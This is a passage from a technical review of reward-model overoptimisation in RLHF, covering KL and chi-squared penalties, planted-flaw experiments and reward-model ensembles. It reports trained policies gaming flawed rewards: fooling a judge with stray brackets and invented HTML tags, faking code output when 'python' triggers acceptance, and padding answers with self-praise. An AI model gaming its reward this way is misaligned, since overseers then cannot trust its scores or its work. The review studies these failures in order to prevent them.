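Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true reward is not enough either. Kwa and colleagues imagine normally distributed true rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes random errors on responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors, because truly outstanding responses are far rarer. Raising the threshold for selection can't push the average true reward above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, since lucky errors carry the better of the mediocre responses over the threshold most easily.)

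### The true gain as a covariance

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in true reward, whatever the relation between reward and error. Let w be the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability:

w = exp(r / β) / E_ref[exp(r / β)]

Then, for each prompt,

mean true reward after training − mean true reward before = Cov_ref(true reward, w)

The mean true reward after training equals the reference policy's average of w times the true reward. Because w averages 1, subtracting the original mean leaves the covariance between w and the true reward under the reference policy.

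Training therefore helps only if the responses with large weights tend to have higher true reward. A good correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't guarantee this, because the weights are exponential in the proxy score. In the four-response example, that correlation is 0.63 under the reference policy, which would be a respectable result in a test of a reward model. The covariance between true reward and the weights is 0.09 at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is −1.74, because the rare response has a weight of about 7,700 and no other response has a weight above 1.

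Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a policy trained on the proxy reward with one trained on the true reward. The difference in mean true reward depends on exp(error/β), although an error that is identical for every response cancels out. Halving β squares this factor. When β falls from 1 to 0.5, the factor rises from 4.5 to 20 for the padded response, which the reward model overrates by 1.5 points, and from about 3,000 to almost 9 million for the rare response, which it overrates by 8 points.

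The covariance involves only the reference policy's responses, so developers can estimate it before training. They sample responses, score them with the reward model and a trusted measure of quality, and calculate the covariance for any β. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this method to predict the gain in the optimised reward, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more.

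Such an estimate is least reliable for out-of-distribution errors, because a sample can miss rare responses entirely. A sample of 1,000 responses has only a 10 percent chance of containing the rare response from the example. If the sample misses it, the estimated mean true reward at β = 0.5 would be about 0.46, but the true mean is −1.44. The padded response would appear about 100 times, so the estimate would include its effect.

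Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, in the worst case, a reward model with low error on its training distribution can still lead to a policy with high regret, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable. They show that similar problems persist when training penalises distance from a reference policy. In a post of the same name, they add that deep learning often does better than the worst case, so it's unclear how many practical failures arise this way.

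### What Gao and colleagues found when they varied the penalty

The formulas describe an ideal policy. To test the penalty in practice, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. They compared gold rewards at equal KL divergence from the initial policy.

A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. The proxy reward was higher with the penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

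The exponential formula suggests why. The policy it describes has the highest expected proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. A KL penalty pushes training towards that policy, so the trained policy moves away from the reference model towards outputs with high proxy reward, including outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and this indirect constraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why.

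They also doubt that KL divergence measures the amount of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while small, targeted changes can greatly alter its behaviour. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar difference on summarisation and safety tasks, where best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum reward for its KL divergence and PPO fell well short.

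Later work by Ackermann and colleagues suggests that the path a policy takes during training also matters. They train in cycles, each using the current policy as the new reference. In theory, this should be equivalent to one run with a weaker penalty. Each cycle multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so four cycles multiply them by exp(4r/β), as would a single run with β/4.

No fixed value of β worked as well as the cycles for training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise. According to the gold model, the model trained with cycles wrote a better summary than the human-written one 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for a fixed penalty. For the larger of two Qwen models, the methods were about equal, at 82.0 and 82.5 percent.

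Real training falls short of the exponential optimum partly because a policy must produce a response before training can reinforce it. If the policy produces the rare response once in 10,000 samples, a short run may never include it. This offers some protection, but the protection depends on the length of the run and the number of responses sampled, and β doesn't guarantee it.

### Charging more for rare responses

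If the trouble with KL divergence is that it charges too little for very rare responses, a steeper charge might help. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

χ² = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that the policy makes 10,000 times as likely counts as 9.2 in the KL average and 10,000 in the chi-squared average.

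They start by defining a proxy reward as r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward for the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also adopts this definition. Reward hacking in this sense is narrower than reward exploitation, since a policy can exploit errors and still end up somewhat better than it began.

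Measuring each reward in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. The objective is therefore to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty is stronger when the correlation r is weaker.

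In the four-response example, with r at 0.63, this rule sets λ at about 0.45. The best policy then writes the better response 64 percent of the time, the padded one 36 percent and the rare one 0.2 percent. Its mean true reward is 0.64, well above the 0.40 achieved with the best KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty almost eliminates the rare response, but the padded response becomes more than three times as common as under the reference policy, because neither penalty increases much when an already common response becomes a few times more common.

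To apply the rule, developers need the correlation r between proxy and true reward, which they can only estimate by measuring true reward on a sample of responses. That sample can also miss rare responses, although the bound covers them if r is correct.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend applying the penalty to a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Each decision looked close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in occupancy improved on the reference policy, but penalising differences in individual decisions did not.

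The two versions are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response and stops. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, where small changes in each step can add up.

The evidence for chi-squared over KL in RLHF itself is thin. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and trained each kind of policy with five random seeds, choosing the best penalty strength for each:

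| Policy | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty and its results varied less, but its lead of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Both penalties did much better than no penalty.

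### Where the KL penalty earns its place

The same table shows the main benefit of a KL penalty, which is that the policy ended a little above its starting point instead of far below it. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that stopping training early might have had a similar effect, but a penalty doesn't require anyone to pick the right time to stop.

Ackermann and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen 2.5 with and without a KL penalty. In the chat experiments, a reward model supplied the reward, and the figures are win rates against reference answers. In the maths experiments, the reward came from either a language model judge or a rule that checked the answer, and the figures are accuracies.

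| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Maths, judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Maths, judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Maths, rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
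| Maths, rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty helped in every case where a model supplied the reward. The effect was largest for the larger maths model trained with a judge, which lost almost all its ability without a penalty and improved by 18 points with one. One policy fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Such output is very unlikely under the reference policy, so a KL penalty works best against this kind of exploit.

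When a rule checked the answers, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. When the reward is accurate, staying close to the reference policy mostly limits what the policy can learn. Several recent training recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, drop the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

Ackermann and colleagues also had to search for the best penalty strength for each model size. In the four-response example, a factor of two in β separates a small gain from a large loss. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the loss. Choosing β well requires some measure of true reward that the policy isn't being trained on.

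## What happens when each cause is built into the training data on purpose?

Nobody knows every flaw in an ordinary preference dataset, so more than one explanation usually fits when a policy exploits the reward model. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known flaw in a task where they can compute the true reward exactly.

### Three flawed rewards for Sudoku

Pang and colleagues chose Sudoku because a program can check every answer. A valid grid has 81 cells and contains each number from 1 to 9 once in every row, column and three-by-three box. The policy reads the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, row by row, and must fill in the rest. The reward model is a small classifier that estimates the probability that the finished grid is valid. Although it learned from single grids labelled valid or invalid rather than from pairs, its output still serves as a proxy reward.

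The first dataset had a million grids, including 500 invalid ones labelled valid. Those 500 all ended in 7, and no other grid did. This imitates annotators who consistently mislabel one rare kind of text.

In the second dataset the labels were correct, but a simple feature predicted them almost perfectly. In 99.9 percent of the invalid grids, the last nine cells repeated a number, which never happens in a valid grid. Nine random numbers from 1 to 9 are all different only 0.09 percent of the time (9!/9⁹), so random invalid grids show this correlation even if nobody builds it in.

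The third dataset also had correct labels, but every grid in it ended in 1. Since the digits in Sudoku are interchangeable, eight in nine valid grids end in a different digit, and the reward model's training data included none of these.

| | Wrong labels | Natural correlation | Missing coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids labelled valid / invalid | 500,000 / 500,000 | 200,000 / 200,000 | 200,000 / 200,000 |
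| Reward model's test accuracy | 99.3% | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| Invalid grids it overrates | All of 1,000 ending in 7 | Non-repeating ones, average score 0.983 | 659 of 1,000 not ending in 1, against 1 of 1,000 ending in 1 |
| Proxy reward during training | Above 0.8 | About 0.96 on average | Above 0.8 |
| Policy's grids that are valid | Under 15% | About 7% | Under 10% |

With the wrong labels, about 85 percent of the policy's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1 percent of the correct answers. With the natural correlation, most grids avoided repetition in the last nine cells, but 92.8 percent of those were invalid anyway. (These figures cover the first 1,500 training steps.)

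Imitation was much less sensitive than reinforcement learning to the wrong labels, which made up 0.05 percent of the data. A policy trained only to copy the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, completed 74.7 percent of grids correctly. With reinforcement learning, the error became the policy's most common behaviour.

Pang and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. They used a KL penalty throughout, but in the Sudoku experiments they generally chose the penalty strength that gave the highest proxy reward, a choice that favours exploitation.

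### Why the reward and the test accuracy look the same

In all three experiments, the proxy reward was high and most grids were wrong. Someone who saw only the reward during training couldn't tell which flaw the data contained. Test accuracy wouldn't identify the flaw either, although the reason differs between the datasets.

With the wrong labels, a model scores higher on the test set if it learns the error. A perfect judge of validity would disagree with 500 labels in a million and score 99.95 percent, while a model that also accepted the bad grids ending in 7 would score 100 percent. With the natural correlation, the error barely lowers the test score. A model that looked only at the last nine cells would misjudge about 200 of 400,000 grids and still score 99.95 percent. With the missing coverage, the test set contains no grid ending in 2 to 9, so the reward model's scores for those grids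 don't affect its accuracy.

The flaws become visible only when someone tests the right grids. Pang and colleagues tested 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, which they knew to try because they had planted the flaw.

The three causes may also be less separate than the design suggests. In the second experiment, about 13,000 of the policy's grids repeated a number in the last nine cells. A reward model that relied on repetition alone would have scored them near zero, but their average score was 0.67. The policy always starts from at least 36 correct cells, whereas a random invalid grid is wrong almost everywhere. The reward model may have scored the policy's grids highly because they were nearly valid, a kind of mistake that was rare in its training data. If so, the experiment on spurious correlation also contains an out-of-distribution error.

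### A spurious correlation as missing counterexamples

Only about 200 of the 200,000 invalid grids in the second dataset had no repeated digit in the last row. If there had been many more, the reward model would have had to check the other rows, the columns and the boxes to fit the labels. The spurious correlation can therefore also be described as a gap in coverage, since the data contained too few invalid grids like these. The first dataset had a similar gap, since it contained no correctly labelled grid ending in 7.

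Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the name latent positivity to the requirement, described earlier, that every combination of features can appear:

0 < P(prompt has features a, first response has b, second response has c) < 1, for all a, b and c

They prove that under latent positivity, the average label for pairs with given features reveals the preference for a new pair with the same features. The proof also assumes that the features capture everything that affects the reward, and that no hidden factor influences both which texts people see and which they prefer. Latent positivity can still hold when two features are strongly correlated, but not when the correlation is perfect.

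The condition is very hard to meet for text because just ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of response and about a million kinds of pair. A reward model can learn from fewer kinds of pair because it scores each response separately, but developers still can't collect counterexamples to a feature they haven't noticed.

More data of the same kind can help when the missing examples are rare, but not when they are entirely absent. Ten times as many grids like those in the second dataset would include about 2,000 counterexamples instead of 200, which might weaken the spurious correlation. The grids in the third dataset would all still end in 1, even with ten times as many. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that more data of the same kind reduces out-of-distribution errors and leaves spurious features alone.

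Counterexamples don't help if the labellers share the mistake or want something different from other readers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts, ask about niche topics and prefer the jargon-filled answers they receive. More labels from the same experts wouldn't show what other readers want.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built spurious correlations into small grid-world tasks. In some tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. When the agent goes straight to its goal and stops, still water coincides with success, even though stopping anywhere would calm the water. Reward models learned the goal with some random seeds and the spurious feature with others. In a task with lava to avoid, standard training gave an average return of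 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Choosing more informative comparisons, with the same labelling budget, raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The evidence is modest, with five seeds per method, but it fits the idea that the data lacked the right comparisons.

A similar experiment used a real language reward model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in a dataset of 700,000 pairs, and to none of the rejected ones. The phrase therefore appeared in about 70,000 preferred responses and few or no rejected ones. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on this data.

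They then added the phrase at random to responses from an ordinary language model and applied best-of-n. The reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than did a second reward model, whose training data also included comparisons in which such responses lost. With the phrase on only 5 percent of responses, best-of-64 has at least one to choose from about 96 percent of the time. The responses were otherwise ordinary, so the policy could exploit this flaw without writing anything far from the data.

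### Translation and summarisation

Pang and colleagues also looked for flaws that nobody had planted. They trained one translation reward on expert annotations of errors in machine translations, so that it scored each word by whether it was likely to be correct. The experts had marked 98.3 percent of ellipses ("...") as free of error. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. Translation quality did not improve. On BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, the policy never scored above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained by imitation.

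In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct", writing that a newspaper had "been able to conduct the military information". The word made up 0.01 percent of the annotated text, and about 95 percent of its uses were marked correct. That rate may be ordinary, because most words in a translation are correct. The cause again seems to be a lack of counterexamples. The annotated translations probably contained few nonsensical uses of "conduct", so the reward model had little chance to learn that they were wrong.

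Their other two cases came from gaps in the training data. In one, a reward model scored summaries for faithfulness to a set of articles, and its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90 percent of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens. Pang and colleagues treat this as underspecification, though they acknowledge that a nearly empty summary is technically faithful. The reward may therefore have measured faithfulness accurately but not whether a summary was informative.

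The second case used BLEURT, a translation metric trained on human ratings. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, with repeats making up more than 40 percent of their three-token sequences. Among the policy's translations of long passages, highly repetitive ones averaged 42.7 and those with little repetition averaged 42.3. The metric did not penalize this serious defect, and long translations became more repetitive during training. A stronger KL penalty did not remove the problem.

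### How a spurious feature leads out of the data

In simulated robot tasks, the two explanations described successive steps of the same failure. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of robot runs and computed the labels from a known true reward. To get both good and bad runs, they mixed random actions into an expert policy. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards.

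| Task | Test accuracy, 52,326 pairs | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing policies got higher learned rewards than the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the problem was in the rewards. More data helped a lot in the feeding task but very little in the other two.

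In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs. As long as the spoon is in front, its signed distance from the mouth (positive in front, negative behind) equals its actual distance. The reward model learned to prefer a smaller signed distance, so it would score a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth (signed distance −10) above one at the mouth (signed distance 0). The policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

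In the reaching task, the arm's speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data. The reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it far faster than in the training runs. As with the 1,000-word answer earlier, a small weight multiplied by an extreme value gave a large score. The spurious feature pushed the policy toward high speeds, and the lack of data at those speeds left the error uncorrected.

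Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs. In the reaching task, speed and joint angles have no effect on the true reward. Removing such distractor features greatly improved the policy, and the more of them remained, the worse it did. In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward depends on that position, but the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between the two.

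They also hid necessary information from the reward model. In the feeding task, when the reward model couldn't observe the food, the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. Its success rate was 4.0 percent, compared with 97.3 percent when the reward model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained with the true reward reached 99.0 percent without observing the food, so the reward model needed information that the policy didn't need.

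Noisy labels did less obvious damage. The simulated annotators sometimes preferred the worse of two runs, which made just under 3 percent of the labels wrong. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. To see why, the researchers measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, both on the training data and on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning. They made this comparison for two sizes of reward model. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards are equivalent.

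| Reward model | Distance on the training data | Distance on states reached by policies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the reward model that better matched the true reward on its own data was less accurate on the outputs the policies produced. The differences are small, particularly for label noise, but they show that a reward model can fit its data better and still be worse for training a policy.

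Missing information was an exception, because checking the reward model on its own training data would have revealed the problem before any policy training. The reward model whose input left out the food had a distance of 0.684 on that data.

If policies exploit a learned reward because they reach states outside its training data, penalizing them for reaching such states should help. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish states in the reward model's data from states that policies had reached, then reduced the reward by a penalty based on the classifier's output. Unlike the usual KL penalty in RLHF, this penalty measured distance from the preference data. It made the results worse, and the researchers suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the classifier too. The penalty may never have kept the policy near the data, so this result doesn't refute the out-of-distribution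 explanation.

Later robot studies support the link between unfamiliar states and failure, but show that one doesn't always lead to the other. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data and the success of the resulting policy.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied robots that search for actions with a high learned score. One scorer for opening a drawer was 88 percent accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the actions the search proposed correlated at only 0.07 with the true reward. Another scorer, for a hopping robot, did poorly on its labelled data (0.08) but well on the proposed actions (0.66). In a window-opening task, most states lay outside the data even without search, yet searching still improved the results.

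### Planted flaws in larger language models

The Sudoku policy had 43,000 parameters, and the robot reward models were small networks with no pretraining. A current reward model starts with broad knowledge of language, which might stop it from treating a final 7 as a sign of quality. But the 9-billion-parameter reward model learned to favour a stock phrase, so pretraining doesn't prevent the problem.

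It is easier to test whether a larger policy will exploit a planted flaw. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimals. A program checked the answers, and the researchers added errors to its verdicts. Random errors at rates of 20 or 50 percent mostly just slowed learning. When the program instead accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models improved but levelled off below their usual accuracy. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero, as the models learned to write imitation code and invent its output.

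The reason is that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, which depends on some property of the response, but can't make a random error more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty answer checkers, calls a systematic error exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This is also how 500 wrong labels in a million could ruin the Sudoku policy, since they all fell on grids that the policy could easily learn to write.

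To find out why some triggers do more harm than others, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase t they computed a conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is how far a response's true reward lies above or below the average for the same question, in standard deviations. A positive value means that the phrase tends to appear in correct answers. The outcome depended on this value and on how common the phrase was before training:

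| Phrase before training | Goes with correct answers | Goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Phrase spreads, accuracy levels off | Phrase fades, little effect |

The program made only the planted mistakes, so unfamiliar text couldn't cause others. A rewarded feature can therefore ruin a 7-billion-parameter policy even without the extrapolation errors that a learned reward would add.

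Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a reward for open-ended answers. A 27-billion-parameter language model graded the answers of a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers added a bonus for one feature at a time, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the other two.

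The policy began exploiting a feature earlier when that feature was more common in good answers at the start of training. On instruction-following tasks, for example, exploitation began at step 116 for a feature that was slightly more common in good answers and at step 478 for self-praise, which was much less common in them. Self-praise did the most damage once the policy learned to exploit it. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

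These two studies gave the reward a fixed preference for a feature. They test the spurious-feature explanation in larger models but not the out-of-distribution one, because neither left a region out of a reward model's training data, as the third Sudoku dataset did. Their rewards came from a program or a prompted language model rather than a reward model trained on human preferences.

Planted flaws may also be easier to exploit than those that occur naturally. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judge models that sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against these judges, after first teaching it to produce such answers occasionally. Before training they calculated each pattern's exposure:

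exposure = (policy's rate of producing the pattern) × (judge's rate of accepting it)

In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of them. Without the special preparation, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns studied, and the control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even against the most vulnerable judge.

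## Do separately trained reward models make the same mistakes?

Comparing separately trained reward models can help distinguish out-of-distribution errors from spurious features. When the preference data don't determine a score, it depends on chance details of training, such as the network's initial weights, so errors in these scores should differ between training runs. A spurious preference for length, however, is learned from the data and should recur in every run.

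The same reasoning predicts when it helps to average the scores of several reward models, a combination known as an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error on a response into a part c that all J models share and a part u of its own. If the parts are independent,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement between the models = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

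Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of two independent parts, one shared by all the models and one specific to that model, and each part has a variance of 1. A single model then has an error variance of 2, an average of five models has 1.2, and an average of a hundred has 1.01. Averaging shrinks the model-specific errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. The models' scores differ only because of the model-specific errors, so they can be close together even when the shared error is large.

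Separately trained reward models can share errors that come from chance patterns in the data, as well as from spurious features. If an odd phrase occurs in three pairs and the response containing it happens to be preferred each time, every model trained on those pairs learns from the same three preferences.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Most researchers can vary only the last stage of training, because pretraining is expensive. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied both pretraining and reward model training. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using different initial weights and different samples of the same web corpus. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model with different random seeds, which gave them 25 reward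 models at each size.

For two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human preferences. The third task was to summarise news articles without adding unsupported claims, and its reward model learned from pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 percent on assistant answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

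They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries of each post, and the other models scored its choice. This table gives the average scores at the largest size:

| Who scored the chosen summary | One random summary | Best of 64 | Share of the chooser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 100% |
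| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 89% |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 76% |

When two reward models scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one 57 percent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40 percent if they didn't, compared with 6 percent expected by chance.

Some of this gap would appear even on familiar text, because scores are noisy and the summary a reward model scores highest out of 64 tends to be one it overrates. Two reward models can also disagree on ordinary pairs despite equal accuracy, since each can be right 71 percent of the time but wrong on different pairs.

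Reinforcement learning gives stronger evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled the policy's summaries every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training went on, as expected if the reward models are underspecified. The divergence was greater under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found that ten reward models trained on the same data gave different scores to the same benchmark responses. Part of that spread may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the preferences that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Eisenstein and colleagues limited these shifts by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Without this term, the median or lowest score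 in an ensemble would be meaningless.

### How much averaging helped

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in the fine-tuning seed alone or in the pretraining seed. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, served as the judge. With best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the win rates against the initial policy were:

| Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
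|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Single models evidently made errors that other runs did not repeat. Both kinds of ensemble used the same preference data, so the extra gain from varying the pretraining seed suggests that some errors common to all the fine-tuning runs came from the pretrained network they shared.

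Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward models. The next table shows the judge's average score for assistant answers after training against the smallest reward models, with three strengths of KL penalty:

| β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

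The ensembles allowed a weaker penalty before scores fell, but at the weakest penalty even the ensemble with five pretraining seeds scored lower than at β = 0.05.

The T5 judge may have overrated the same responses as the reward models because it was trained on the same preference pairs. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those pairs, they found more exploitation, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. PaLM 2 also differs from the T5 judge in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the shared data caused shared errors.

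### Errors that averaging left in place

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' responses had moved far from both the reference policy's responses and those in the preference data. They found five, and ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds didn't prevent any of them.

Two of these mistakes were in the Reddit summaries. The summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer and copied only slightly more than the rejected ones. Both mistakes fit the spurious-feature explanation, since every reward model could learn the same weak correlations and the policy could then amplify them. But the new summaries were also much longer than those in the data, so extrapolation probably added to the error, as it did for the 1,000-word answer in the earlier example.

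The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. As with the nearly empty summaries in Pang and colleagues' experiment, the reward may have measured faithfulness correctly but not informativeness. Ensembles helped little on this task. The researchers suggest that all the reward models led the policy to the same simple strategy.

The fifth change was that the assistant wrote more of its answers as lists. In the data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50 percent when the assistant was trained against the ensemble, and also when it was trained against each of three of the ensemble's five reward models separately.

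### Why the lists fit neither simple explanation

List format doesn't look like an ordinary spurious feature, since it had no overall correlation with preference in these data. Arbitrary extrapolation doesn't explain the lists well either, because averaging across reward models should have removed much of the effect. Lists weren't rare, either. At a rate of 8 percent, the roughly 22,000 training pairs would have included about 3,500 answers in list format.

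The researchers think the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. They cite earlier work showing that ensembles measure uncertainty well near a decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. If optimisation moves the policy there, all the models can be confidently wrong. This can happen even though lists were common in the data, because they may have been common as answers to "give me some ideas" but rare as answers to personal questions.

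The overall figures may also hide a real pattern. Suppose list answers win 65 percent of comparisons when the user asks for ideas and 35 percent when the user wants to talk, and there are equal numbers of each kind. Lists then win half the time overall. A reward model could learn both patterns, and a policy that wrote a list whenever someone asked for ideas would use far more lists without exploiting any error. If the reward model applied the preference for lists too widely, that error would come from the data.

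Readers may have liked the list format while the lists in this dataset tended to have weaker content, so that the two effects cancelled out in the correlation. This is plausible because people who compared Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs preferred structured answers when the rest of the answer stayed nearly the same. In that case, the policy could adopt the format without the weak content, and some of the extra lists would be improvements.

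The pretrained networks may also contribute to the shared mistakes, because all five had the same architecture and were trained on samples of the same corpus. To narrow down the cause, researchers could write each answer both as a list and as prose, score the two versions with all 25 reward models, and compare the results across kinds of prompt.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) studied a policy fitted to the mean score of n reward models under a KL penalty. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from the possible results of training, and define r̄ as the average score over all those results. They proved that as n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of a policy fitted to r̄, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

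If r̄ equals the true reward, the ensemble approaches the best policy for that value of β. If the reward models from every training run tend to overrate the same responses, r̄ contains that bias, and the ensemble converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased r̄.

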